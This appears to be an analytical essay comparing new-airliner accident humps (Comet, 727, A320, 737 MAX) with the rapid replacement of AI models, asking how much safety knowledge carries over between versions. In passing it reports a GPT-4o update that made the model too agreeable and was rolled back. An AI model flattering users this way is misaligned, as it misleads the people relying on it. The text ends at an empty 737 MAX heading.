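# New-type accident humps and the frequent replacement of AI models

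## The question and the terms needed to answer it

New types of airliner have often had more accidents per flight in their first years of service than in later ones. This early excess and the decline that follows are called the new-type accident hump. In those first years, manufacturers find and correct faults, airlines rewrite procedures, and crews get to know the aircraft. The accident rate falls largely because of service experience, which is what people learn from a design's actual use, including its failures.

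Such learning takes years, and airliner programmes last for decades. A type is one certified aircraft design, and a derivative is a modified version of it. The A320 entered service in 1988, according to Airbus, and airlines still take delivery of its derivatives. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists two one-year-old A321neos, which are A320 derivatives, and a 46-year-old Boeing 727 freighter among the aircraft that had accidents in 2025.

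AI models, meaning here the large language models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, are replaced much faster. The following are some of the main releases from two developers, with the day of the month where the developer's announcement or a report of it gives one.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24) | |
| May 2025 | | GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT (14) |
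| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (5) | GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24) | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5) |
| March 2026 | | GPT-5.4 Thinking (5) |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (16) | GPT-5.5 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (28) | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (9) | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (24) | GPT-5.6 Sol (9) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), Claude Opus 5.5 (22) | GPT-6 Astra (3) |
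| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (18) |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the oldest model in Anthropic's column, comes from Plushcap, an index of company posts, and the date for the newest comes from its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The later OpenAI launches appear in MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026), Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

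From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, Anthropic launched a new Opus every 60 days on average. Developers withdraw models at a similar pace. Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from the model selector in its apps on 16 January 2026, 164 days after launching it, and OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT about six months after launch. Businesses that build on these models can often keep an old one somewhat longer by version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version from the provider.

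Suppose that AI models, like airliners, become safer to use as people discover how they fail. The question is how much of that knowledge, if any, still holds when a new version replaces the old one. Carry-over is the share that still holds.

### Accident rates and the two clocks

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of use during which they happened. For airliners, exposure is usually measured in millions of departures. Boeing counted 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures in 2025, or 1.09 per million. Boeing uses departures because accidents correlate more strongly with them than with flight-hours, passenger miles or the number of aircraft in service. That makes sense if much of the danger comes from takeoff and landing, since a long flight has the same number of each as a short one.

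The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in the same year and put the rate at 1.32 per million flights. Its count includes turboprops, while Boeing's covers only jets above 60,000 pounds and excludes those built in China and the former Soviet Union. Boeing also left out Air India Flight 171, the 787 that crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, because an international study group still classed the event as "unknown or undetermined". For a type with few accidents, one such decision can change the accident rate substantially. The problem is more basic with AI models, because nobody has settled on a unit of exposure. A one-line question and a day of unattended programming can both count as one task.

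Years in service and amount of use are different measures of a product's age. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of car fuel pumps, whose life engineers measure in running hours. At 800 hours a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. In a taxi that runs 4,000 hours a year, the same share would fail within one year. For airliners, total use also depends on the size of the fleet. If each aircraft makes five flights a day, 100 aircraft take about five and a half years to reach a million departures, and 1,000 aircraft take less than seven months.

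Whether calendar time or amount of use matters more depends on what has to happen before the accident rate can fall. A rare fault comes to light only after enough use, so heavy use exposes it sooner. An accident investigation or a new training course for pilots takes months, however many flights the type makes. The argument that a model is replaced after four months is therefore weaker than it first seems, but it still has some force. A model that handled ten million tasks a day, to take a round number, would in 100 days handle about as many tasks as the 998 million departures that the jets in Boeing's records have made since 1959. That is enough use to expose rare faults, but 100 days may be too short for people to understand them.

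### What a clean record proves

A new design often has had no accidents yet, and an estimated accident rate of zero is plainly too low. The standard remedy is the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting operations without a single death to use this rule, which they took from the statistician James Hanley.

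If trials are independent and each has probability p of an accident, the chance of no accident in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so p is about 3/n.

So a type with a million accident-free departures could still have a true accident rate as high as 3 per million. That is about sixteen times the rate for the fleet that Boeing tracks, which had six hull losses (aircraft destroyed, or damaged and never repaired) in 2025, or 0.18 per million departures. The type would need about 16.5 million departures without a hull loss to bring the upper bound down to the fleet's rate. The 747-8 has never had a hull loss, but it has made fewer than a million departures.

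NIST explains that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the testers see, and hardly on how many units they test. A test in which 5 out of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. Because safer products fail less often, testing more units adds less precision, and their safety is harder to show.

The true rate may also lie far below the bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the objection that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) went further in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, arguing that an analyst who has observed zero events should also use whatever else is known, because caution for its own sake can lead to worse decisions.

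The other obvious evidence about a new version of anything is its predecessor's record. Suppose the old design made 10 million departures and the new one has made 100,000, both without an accident. If the old record counts for nothing, the upper bound on the new design's accident rate is 30 per million departures. If each old departure is worth half a new one, the bound drops to 0.59 per million, about fifty times lower. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the weight given to the old departures. That weight has to come from knowing what changed between the designs, because the accident counts cannot supply it.

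The rule also assumes independent trials, but a million near-identical requests to the same AI model may test little more than one request would.

### The bathtub curve

The accident hump is easy to confuse with the well-known bathtub curve, because both show early trouble. Engineers usually get a bathtub curve when they plot the failure rate of a population of components against age. NIST divides the curve into three periods. The rate starts high and drops quickly over some weeks or months in the early failure period, stays level for most of the product's life, and climbs again in the wear-out period as materials degrade.

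The bathtub curve describes individual units as they age, while the accident hump describes the aging of their design. An A321neo that left the factory last year is at the start of its own bathtub curve and may have loose fittings that inspectors missed, although its design has been in service for years. A perfectly built aircraft of a brand-new type can have a design fault that no one has encountered yet, and a crew that has never seen the type malfunction.

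Software has almost no manufacturing variation. Every copy of a model is the same, so a fault in one copy is in all of them. Copies also don't wear out, though they can become outdated as the world changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose training ended in January and which doesn't know about programming libraries released in March. Therefore, only the hump, of the two curves, has a plausible counterpart in AI.

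### Model versions and the systems around them

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights that a developer offers under its own name or date. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the developer usually trains the model, freezes the weights, evaluates the result and deploys it. The weights then stay the same until the next update. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it looks the name up in stored text and its weights do not change. Models that kept learning during use would have no clear boundary between versions, but the leading systems do not yet work that way.

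Product names don't reliably identify model versions. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and reversed the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable, but users saw the name "GPT-4o" throughout.

A frozen model, like an airliner, does not learn from the people who use it. In both cases, people retain the experience and record it in the manuals, tests and software they write.

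Much of that material is separate from the weights. A deployed AI system also includes standing instructions from the developer, tools such as web search, filters that block some requests or answers, and settings such as how long the model may reason before it replies. Developers change these independently of the weights. In May 2025 OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions so that it would call the image generator when users wanted a picture. In January 2026 the company cut the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, lowered one setting more than it intended, and corrected that setting in February. Two products can also share a base model and differ in their safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, without releasing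 a new model.

In the reverse case, the weights change and the rest stays the same. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, conversations that users had begun with it continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Users keep their saved instructions and their habits, including their sense of what they need to check, but some of these may not suit the new model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes advice that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, and that users should consider deleting some of them.

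### Three answers

One answer is that replacing a model resets experience, because nobody can tell from the new weights which old faults are gone and which new ones have appeared. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid only until the next update, when evaluators must test again. On this view, the n in 3/n returns to zero at every release. Two cases support this view. In the GPT-4o episode, what looked like a routine update introduced a fault so serious that OpenAI reversed the update within days. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a new snapshot of its o4-mini model after less than a week because its monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

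The o4-mini case also supports the opposite answer, that most experience carries over. Monitoring already in place caught the problem. Developers keep their tests, filters and staff from one version to the next, and can train the new model on what went wrong with the old. Aviation offers a parallel. Airbus sorts jet types into four generations by technology and reports that the later ones have had lower accident rates, which it credits partly to navigation displays and to flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits. Airbus has an interest in this finding, since its own aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025, and newer jets have also flown in a period of better training and regulation. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with experience resetting fully with each new type. It does not rule out a hump, because each new type could start with an accident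 rate above its own later rate but below its predecessor's.

Others would reject the comparison. A new airliner usually flies the same mission as the one it replaces, so a departure is much the same kind of exposure on both. A new AI model often gets work that nobody gave the old one. During 2026 Anthropic let Claude operate users' computers, then send their email, then read their linked bank accounts. If accidents per task rise after a new release, the cause could be the model's novelty or the difficulty of its new work. A steady rate could also mean that a safer model is doing more dangerous work.

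## Accident statistics for new airliner types

The most direct statistical evidence for a new-type accident hump is a chart titled "Accident Rates by Years Following Introduction", which Boeing printed in its annual accident summaries and later withdrew. It plotted hull losses and fatal accidents per million departures against the years since aircraft entered service. Boeing sorted aircraft types into four generations and drew one curve for each generation, so the chart did not show individual types. The table lists the generations in the 2001 summary, along with accident figures from elsewhere in that summary.

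| Generation | Main types | Accidents, 1992–2001 | Accidents per million departures, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Comet 4, 707, 720, DC-8, Caravelle, Convair 880 and 990 | 49 | 27.2 |
| Second | 727, DC-9, 737-100 and -200, BAC 1-11, Trident, VC-10, F28 | 130 | 2.8 |
| Early widebody | 747-100 to -300, DC-10, L-1011, A300 | 53 | 5.3 |
| Current | MD-80, 757, 767, 737-300 and later, A310, A320, 747-400, MD-11, A330, A340, 777, 717 | 161 | 1.5 |

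### The chart and its withdrawal

Boeing printed no values beside the curves, so their height can only be estimated from the vertical axis. The axis ran to 50 accidents per million departures in Boeing's summary for 2000, and to 60 in its summaries for 2001, 2002 and 2003. The highest point, presumably at the start of the first-generation curve, was therefore somewhere around 50.

The insurer Allianz published a similar chart in 2014, with the same four groups. A reader asked about that chart on Aviation Stack Exchange, in a thread titled *are new airliners less safe than older the two first years after* (2018). The reader noted that the current generation had fewer than two accidents per million departures except in its first year or two, when its rate was higher than those of the second generation and the early widebodies at the same age. Another participant thought all four curves looked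 like bathtubs, but doubted that such small numbers could support a conclusion.

Boeing also does not say in its summaries whether it counts years from each type's own entry into service or from that of the first type in its group. If it counts from the first type's entry, the 777 joined the current generation's curve about fifteen years after the MD-80, and any trouble it had when new would appear as a small bump around year fifteen. If it counts from each type's own entry, the right-hand end of every curve reflects only the oldest types in the group. The data start in 1959 with the Comet 4, so they leave out the original Comet of 1952. Airlines lost four of 21 original Comets before the type was grounded in 1954, and including those losses would have made the first curve start even higher.

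In July 2007, in the summary covering 2006, Boeing announced that it had stopped assigning types to generations and had dropped the chart. It said the chart's message had become "misleading because many other factors were significant contributors to the curves generated". Boeing did not name those factors or deny that new types have more accidents. Its reason fits the figures it has published since well, although as a manufacturer it had an interest in the matter and it unveiled the 787 that same month.

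### Allianz's figures

The 2014 chart appeared in Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study*, which the insurer produced with Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. According to the study, aircraft have historically had more accidents when first introduced and again at the end of their design life. Several numbers printed near the chart are wrong or misplaced.

The most serious error is in the figure that seems to support the hump best. Allianz gives a first generation of piston-engined airliners from Douglas, Lockheed, Convair and Vickers a rate of 27.2 accidents per million departures over their first ten years. But 27.2 is Boeing's figure for first-generation *jets* between 1992 and 2001, when the 707 and DC-8 designs were more than thirty years old and the aircraft were near the end of their careers. Allianz's rates for the other three generations, 2.8, 5.3 and 1.5, also match Boeing's for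 1992 to 2001, so they don't measure the early years either.

The study also gives the 707's rate as "one death per 4.2 million departures". Boeing's table, which Allianz reprints four pages later, lists 4.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, or one per 234,000 departures, so the text makes the 707 look about eighteen times safer than it was. For the 727, the text lists 100 fatal accidents, but the table lists 94 hull losses, 55 of them fatal.

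Allianz reports that the 707 had nine fatal accidents in its first five years, but that count can't be turned into a rate without the number of departures in those years. The study therefore adds almost nothing to the chart that Boeing had already withdrawn.

### Why generation averages cannot show a hump

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* still groups aircraft by generation. Generation 3 jets have electronic cockpit displays, and generation 4 jets have computerised (fly-by-wire) controls. Over the ten years to 2025, generation 3 had 0.14 fatal accidents and 0.44 hull losses per million flights, while generation 4 had 0.04 fatal accidents and 0.10 hull losses.

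These figures compare generations that have been in service for decades. Airbus starts each generation's curve in its tenth year, so the curve for generation 4 starts in 1997, the A320's tenth year in service. That first point is an average over the preceding decade, so two or three bad years at the beginning would raise it somewhat, but the curve would not show that they came first.

An older edition, Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015*, did include the early years. When a generation had flown for less than ten years, Airbus averaged over the years it had flown. It also drew each curve as a dotted line until the aircraft it covered were making a million flights a year, because with fewer flights a handful of accidents can produce a very high peak. Even at a million flights a year, the annual rate can vary widely by chance. If the true rate is one accident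 per million flights, a group making a million flights a year will have no accidents in 37% of years and two or more in 26%.

Grouping types by generation can also hide a new type completely. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, but Airbus puts it in generation 3, which dates from 1980. Airbus therefore counts the two MAX crashes in the type's first two years as accidents of a generation nearly forty years old.

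The Airbus figures provide some evidence that early learning is not the only reason accident rates fall. In the ten years to 2015, the fatal accident rate was 0.20 per million flights for generation 3 and 0.10 for generation 4. Both rates have fallen substantially since then, even though the A320 had already been flying for 27 years in 2015. Some of the improvement may come from newer types joining each group, but much of the rest probably comes from changes that helped aircraft of all ages.

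### Two crashes in 300,000 departures

The 737 MAX illustrates what a few accidents can and cannot establish. Boeing's summary for 2018 lists one hull loss for the type and a rate of 4.90 per million departures, which implies about 204,000 departures by the end of that year. Regulators grounded the type ten weeks later, in March 2019. If the growing fleet had made about 300,000 departures by then, its two crashes give a rate of 6.7 per million.

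If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Call the expected number of crashes λ. The 95% confidence interval then has two limits:

- At the lower limit, two or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time: 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 0.242.
- At the upper limit, two or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time: e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ = 7.22.

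Dividing both limits by 0.3 million departures gives an interval from 0.8 to 24 crashes per million departures, a thirtyfold range. The total of 300,000 departures is an assumption, but with 400,000 the lower limit would still be 0.6.

Even the lower limit is high for a modern jet. The MAX's predecessors, the 737-600 to -900, had 19 hull losses in about 100 million departures by the end of 2018, or 0.19 per million. At that rate, the chance of two or more losses in 300,000 departures is about 1 in 640. That figure overstates the evidence against the MAX, because people single it out for having crashed. Boeing's table names 36 types, and if each had a 1 in 640 chance of starting this badly, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5%. This is still fairly strong evidence that the MAX was unusually dangerous. The calculation also treats the crashes as independent, although both involved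 the same flight-control software.

The type's later record makes the case much stronger. By the end of 2025 the MAX still had only two hull losses, and Boeing put its rate at 0.27 per million departures, which implies about 7.4 million departures. Airlines made roughly 7.1 million of those after the grounding, without losing an aircraft. By the rule of three, the later rate is probably below 0.42 per million, so its interval does not overlap the early one, which starts at 0.8.

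The MAX did have an accident hump, since its accident rate fell by at least half and probably by much more. But regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it, so the fall did not come simply from pilots and airlines getting used to it.

### Era, operators and repair costs

A type's age is the calendar year minus its year of introduction, so the effects of the three are hard to separate, especially for the first jets. Allianz reports that US and Canadian operators had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than two a decade later. Nearly every jet was new in 1959, so the fall looks like a new-type hump, but the overall rate fell even as airlines introduced the 727, the DC-9 and the 737 during that decade. Airbus points to progress in simulators, airports, air traffic control and weather forecasting, among other things.

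Accident rates also depend on the operator. Boeing counted 0.96 hull losses or fatal accidents per million departures on scheduled passenger flights in the decade to 2003, and 2.64 on all other flights, such as cargo and charter. Large airlines often buy aircraft new and sell them to smaller companies years later. If the first owners operate them more safely, a type's accident record will make the design look safer than it is in the early years and less safe than it is in later years.

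The first-generation jets had reached that last stage by the 1990s. Between 1992 and 2001 they had 49 accidents in about 1.8 million departures, around 1% of the world's total. Of their five accidents in 2001, two were in Colombia and one each in Brazil, Liberia and Congo. The rate of 27.2 accidents per million departures may therefore reflect who was still flying a 707 in 2001, and where, as much as the 707 itself.

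Boeing's summaries allow a rough test. Dividing a type's hull losses by its hull-loss rate gives its total departures so far. The increases in losses and departures from one edition to a later one then give the rate for the years between. The table applies this method to types that entered service from 1980 to 1990, using the summaries for 2003 and 2018, with the number of hull losses in brackets.

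| Type | Hull losses per million departures, introduction to 2003 | Hull losses per million departures, 2004–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MD-80 and MD-90 | 0.38 (12) | 1.5 (23) |
| 767 | 0.37 (4) | 0.7 (7) |
| 757 | 0.37 (5) | 0.1 (1) |
| A310 | 1.68 (6) | 5.1 (6) |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 0.37 (17) | 1.3 (40) |
| A320 family, without the neo | 0.51 (9) | 0.14 (16) |
| 747-400 | 0.83 (3) | 1.4 (7) |
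| MD-11 | 3.73 (5) | 3.3 (5) |

The rate rose for five of the eight types. It fell clearly only for the A320 family and the 757, and the 757's fall is based on five losses in the first period and one in the second. The figures are approximate because Boeing revised old records and reworded its definition of a hull loss between the two editions. The first column also covers between 13 and 23 years, so it could hide a two-year hump. Still, if types reliably became safer with experience, the rate should have fallen for most of them.

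The contrast between the A320 and the older 737s suggests one reason. Airbus kept building A320s throughout the period, so airlines kept adding new ones. Boeing had stopped making the 737-300, -400 and -500 by 2004, so airlines could add only used ones, and that fleet grew older.

Repair costs exaggerate the late rise further, because an old aircraft is often not worth repairing and then counts as a hull loss. In 2018 hail hit a 20-year-old 737-300 over Argentina, and the owner wrote it off. In 2025 hail badly damaged a seven-year-old A321neo over Poland, but it did not count as a hull loss. In 2007 Boeing gave this effect of age as one reason for putting less emphasis on hull losses. Only eight of the 22 hull losses in 2005 were fatal. The same bias hides part of any early hump, since a new aircraft is usually worth repairing.

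Crew training is the hardest factor to isolate. Boeing listed 136 hull losses with a known primary cause for the decade to 2003. Investigators blamed the flight crew for 84 and the aircraft for 19. Unfamiliarity with a new type could well explain some of the 84, but so could too little training in general. A Lion Air 737-800 that crashed into the sea off Bali in 2013 had been in service for less than 60 days, but its type had been flying since the 1990s. Allianz reports that the Indonesian authorities blamed poor pilot training. Boeing stopped publishing the list of primary causes in the same edition that dropped the generation chart, saying that a single cause can oversimplify an accident.

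### Types that started well

By this measure, several types had no bad start. At the end of 2003, Boeing listed no hull losses for the 777, the A330, the A340, the 717 or the 737-600 to -900. The 777 had been in service since 1995. Its first fatal hull loss was the Asiana crash at San Francisco in July 2013, after 18 years and about seven million departures. The 787 entered service in 2011 and had passed a million departures without a hull loss by the end of 2018. Its first hull loss was the Air India crash of June 2025, which is not yet in Boeing's table.

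The A330's clean record depends partly on which flights are counted. One crashed on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, killing all seven people on board, but Boeing does not count experimental test flights. Excluding them makes sense for measuring danger to passengers, but it removes some of the best evidence about whether new designs have dangerous faults.

A new type can have a raised accident rate at first and still go years without a loss. Suppose a mature jet has 0.2 hull losses per million departures, and a new one has five times as many. The new type would still have a 37% chance of completing its first million departures without a loss, so the 787's first seven years are compatible with a fivefold hump. But the 777 and the 737-600 to -900 had also each made more than a million departures without a loss by the end of 2003. If all three types had a fivefold hump over their first million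 departures, the chance that none of them would lose an aircraft in that period would be only 5%, so a hump of that size is unlikely to be the rule for modern jets.

Embraer's E-Jets, regional aircraft that entered service in 2004, are a more ambiguous case. Their hull-loss rate per million departures was 0.36 through 2013, about 0.18 from 2014 to 2018 and about 0.06 from 2019 to 2025. The decline looks like steady learning, but the three periods had only three, two and one losses. If the true rate had never changed, at least three of the six losses would still have fallen in the first period about one time in seven.

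Faults that don't cause accidents are far more common and might show a clearer pattern, though a fault can delay a flight without endangering it. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* argues that computerised aircraft go through a longer period of early failures than older ones did, because engineers need more time to find out where the design falls short in practice.

### How large and how general the hump is

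Peer-reviewed research does little to settle the question, because there seems to be no published study that estimates the effect of a type's age, as opposed to an individual aircraft's age, on accident rates while controlling for calendar year, operator and region.

The closest study, *Airbus A32x vs Boeing 737 Safety Occurrences* (Wild, 2023), compares the A320 and 737 families from 2008 to 2019 using data from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Relative to the number of accidents, 18% more people died in the Boeings than expected and 20% fewer in the Airbuses. Wild attributes the difference to the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Without those deaths, the Boeing total is only about 3% above expectation.

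A new type's first two years can dominate a comparison that covers twelve years and two very large fleets. But the difference is less certain than Wild's p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. The test treats each death as a separate event, but people in air crashes die together, so the real sample is closer to two crashes than to 346 deaths. The study also compares whole aircraft families, mixing old and new versions, and was not designed to test whether new types are more dangerous.

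The first jets probably had a much higher accident rate in their early years than later. The rate on Boeing's chart seems to have peaked at around 50 accidents per million departures, while the 707 had 8.8 hull losses per million departures over its whole career. But jet airports, jet training and air traffic control for jets were also new, and nobody has separated their contribution to the early accidents from that of the aircraft.

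Four more recent jet types, the 777, the 737-600 to -900, the 787 and the MAX, together had two hull losses in at least 3.3 million early departures, or roughly 0.6 per million at most. That is about three times the rate of 0.19 per million for the 737-600 to -900 over their career to 2018. Both losses were MAXs, and a different choice of types would change the result. The early hull-loss rate of modern jets could therefore plausibly average up to about three times their later rate, but the excess would come from an occasional type with a serious fault, and most new types probably have a small hump or none.

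## What investigations of early crashes found

An accident rate counts every accident the same way, whether a cabin burst from metal fatigue or a crew misread a display. Investigators look for the cause of each. The table lists 14 early accidents involving four aircraft types that had trouble when new.

| Type and entry into service | Accident | Months since entry | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet, May 1952 | Rome, October 1952 | 6 | 0 |
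| | Karachi, March 1953 | 10 | 11 |
| | Calcutta, May 1953 | 12 | 43 |
| | Elba, January 1954 | 20 | 35 |
| | Naples, April 1954 | 23 | 21 |
| Boeing 727, February 1964 | Lake Michigan, August 1965 | 18 | 30 |
| | Cincinnati, November 1965 | 21 | 58 |
| | Salt Lake City, November 1965 | 21 | 43 |
| | Tokyo Bay, February 1966 | 24 | 133 |
| Airbus A320, April 1988 | Habsheim, June 1988 | 2 | 3 |
| | Bangalore, February 1990 | 22 | 92 |
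| | Strasbourg, January 1992 | 45 | 87 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, May 2017 | Java Sea, October 2018 | 17 | 189 |
| | Ethiopia, March 2019 | 22 | 157 |

These types are well known because they crashed early, so it means little that 11 of the accidents fell between the 10th and 24th months. Nobody writes an accident report about a type that enters service without trouble, as the 777 did, so the reports can show how new designs fail but not how often. A feature that investigators blame for a crash may also have been present in many introductions that went well.

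### The Comet

The Comet was the first jet airliner, and its first serious accidents happened on take-off. In one, at Rome, the captain raised the nose too high, and the wing produced so much drag that the aircraft stopped gaining speed and ran off the end of the runway. The investigators found no fault in the aircraft and blamed the captain's judgement, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Excerpt from the original Aviation Safety Digest Number 1, 1953*.

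Peter Duffey, a Comet first officer who had helped fly the same aircraft to Rome that day, still rejected the finding of pilot error nearly 70 years later. In Flight Safety Australia's *Reprise*, he points out that the artificial horizon had no pitch markings, that the controls felt the same at every speed, and that pilots lost sight of the real horizon once the nose came up. At Karachi, another Comet failed to take off in much the same way. De Havilland's test pilot had briefed its captain on the Rome accident, but neither of the pilots on board had ever made a night take-off in the jet or flown it heavily loaded, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Runway excursion Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1A CF-CUN*. De Havilland then reshaped the front edge of the wing, which is hard to reconcile with blaming the pilots alone.

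The next three Comets broke up in the air. An Indian court attributed the Calcutta crash to a violent thunderstorm. After the Elba crash, the airline BOAC stopped its Comet flights, and a committee of engineers from BOAC, the manufacturer de Havilland and the airworthiness board looked for possible causes. They thought fire was the most likely cause. They also considered fatigue, mainly in the wing, but saw no reason to suspect the cabin structure. De Havilland made changes to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and the Naples aircraft broke up 16 days later.

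Investigators at Farnborough, the British government's aircraft research centre, then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pumped its cabin up to flight pressure. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830, the cabin burst at the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Wreckage from Elba showed metal fatigue beside a small aerial housing window in the cabin roof.

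The British Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that the rules required a cabin test at one and a third times the working pressure, and that De Havilland tested at twice the working pressure. The company and the airworthiness board believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, De Havilland pressurised the front section of a cabin about 16,000 times before a crack at a window corner ended the test. This seemed an ample margin over the Comet's planned life of 10,000 flights.

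But the company had used the same section for the test at double pressure. That test had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, and metal stretched this way carries less stress afterwards at normal pressure. The overload had therefore strengthened the test section where the Comets in service were weak. The court called this at least a partial explanation. Chance may also have contributed, because the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine, and 16,000 cycles is only about five times the 3,060 that the aircraft in the tank survived.

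The court did not blame de Havilland, whose methods followed good practice at the time. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer calls a crash of this sort an "epistemic accident", meaning that engineers had sound reasons for a belief that turned out to be false. He expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative designs.

The airworthiness board's chief technical officer doubted the fatigue finding. He agreed that the cabin had burst, but thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail from fatigue after about 1,000 flights if a typical life was 3,000. He could not suggest another cause. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, and the minister told Parliament that the court could give "no positive answer" on that crash (Hansard, 1955). The official explanation for the Calcutta crash is still the storm, although Duffey suspects a cracked tailplane.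 Wreckage therefore confirms cabin fatigue in only one of the three break-ups, though fatigue very probably explains Naples too.

### The 727

The Salt Lake City crash was the third 727 crash in 87 days, and all three aircraft were approaching to land, according to the local history site The Dead History. Investigators blamed the Cincinnati crash on the crew for not watching the altimeters, but never established why the aircraft at Lake Michigan and Tokyo Bay flew into the water. Even so, people often attribute the whole series to high descent rates.

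The Salt Lake City crash is much clearer. The 727's wing let it use short runways, but with the flaps fully extended the wing produced so much drag that the aircraft could sink very fast. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing Model 727-22*, the crew began the final approach more than 2,000 feet too high and came down at about 2,300 feet per minute, when about 800 was normal. Between 90 and 120 seconds before impact, the first officer, who was flying, tried to add power, but the captain stopped him. The captain applied full power probably five to ten seconds before impact. This was too late, because jet engines of that era could take eight seconds to reach take-off power from idle.

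The aircraft hit the ground 335 feet short of the runway. Its landing gear tore away and cut fuel lines and electrical cables in the fuselage, which started a fire. The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated and concluded that all 91 people on board could have survived the impact, but 43 died.

The board blamed the captain for the crash. United Airlines had ended his jet training in 1961 for unsatisfactory performance and let him resume it in 1962. The FAA's later account puts more emphasis on the crew's unfamiliarity with the aircraft. The captain had flown the 727 for 334 hours and the first officer for only 84, and the FAA thinks airlines did too little to prepare propeller pilots for jets. Both explanations could be right, since a weak pilot is likely to have the most trouble with an unfamiliar aircraft.

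### The A320

At Habsheim, an Air France captain flew an A320 low and slow past an air-show crowd and into trees. Investigators blamed the crew, while the captain maintained that the engines had responded too slowly. At Bangalore, an Indian Airlines crew approached in a mode that kept the engines at idle and noticed too late that the aircraft was losing speed.

The Air Inter crash near Strasbourg also involved an autopilot mode. The A320's autopilot could hold either a vertical speed in feet per minute or a flight path angle in degrees. Pilots set both with the same knob, which they pressed to switch between the two, and both values appeared in the same small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees down showed as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute showed as "-33".

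The crew had planned to land on one runway but had to change to another late in the approach. The captain mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a normal approach speed would have meant descending at roughly 900 feet per minute. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the French commission of investigation thought it quite probable that the crew had selected the wrong mode or value. The commission considered a fault in the control unit very improbable but did not rule it out.

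Other things had also gone wrong. The two pilots had never met before, spoke little and left out required callouts. The captain had 162 hours on the A320, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), and the first officer had 61, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Seven weeks earlier, the captain had reported that another A320 had suddenly descended at 5,000 feet per minute while levelling off. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but found no explanation. An extract published by the FAA (2022) shows that the approach to Strasbourg also lacked the usual level stretch before the final descent, which was unrelated to the aircraft's age.

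### The 737 MAX

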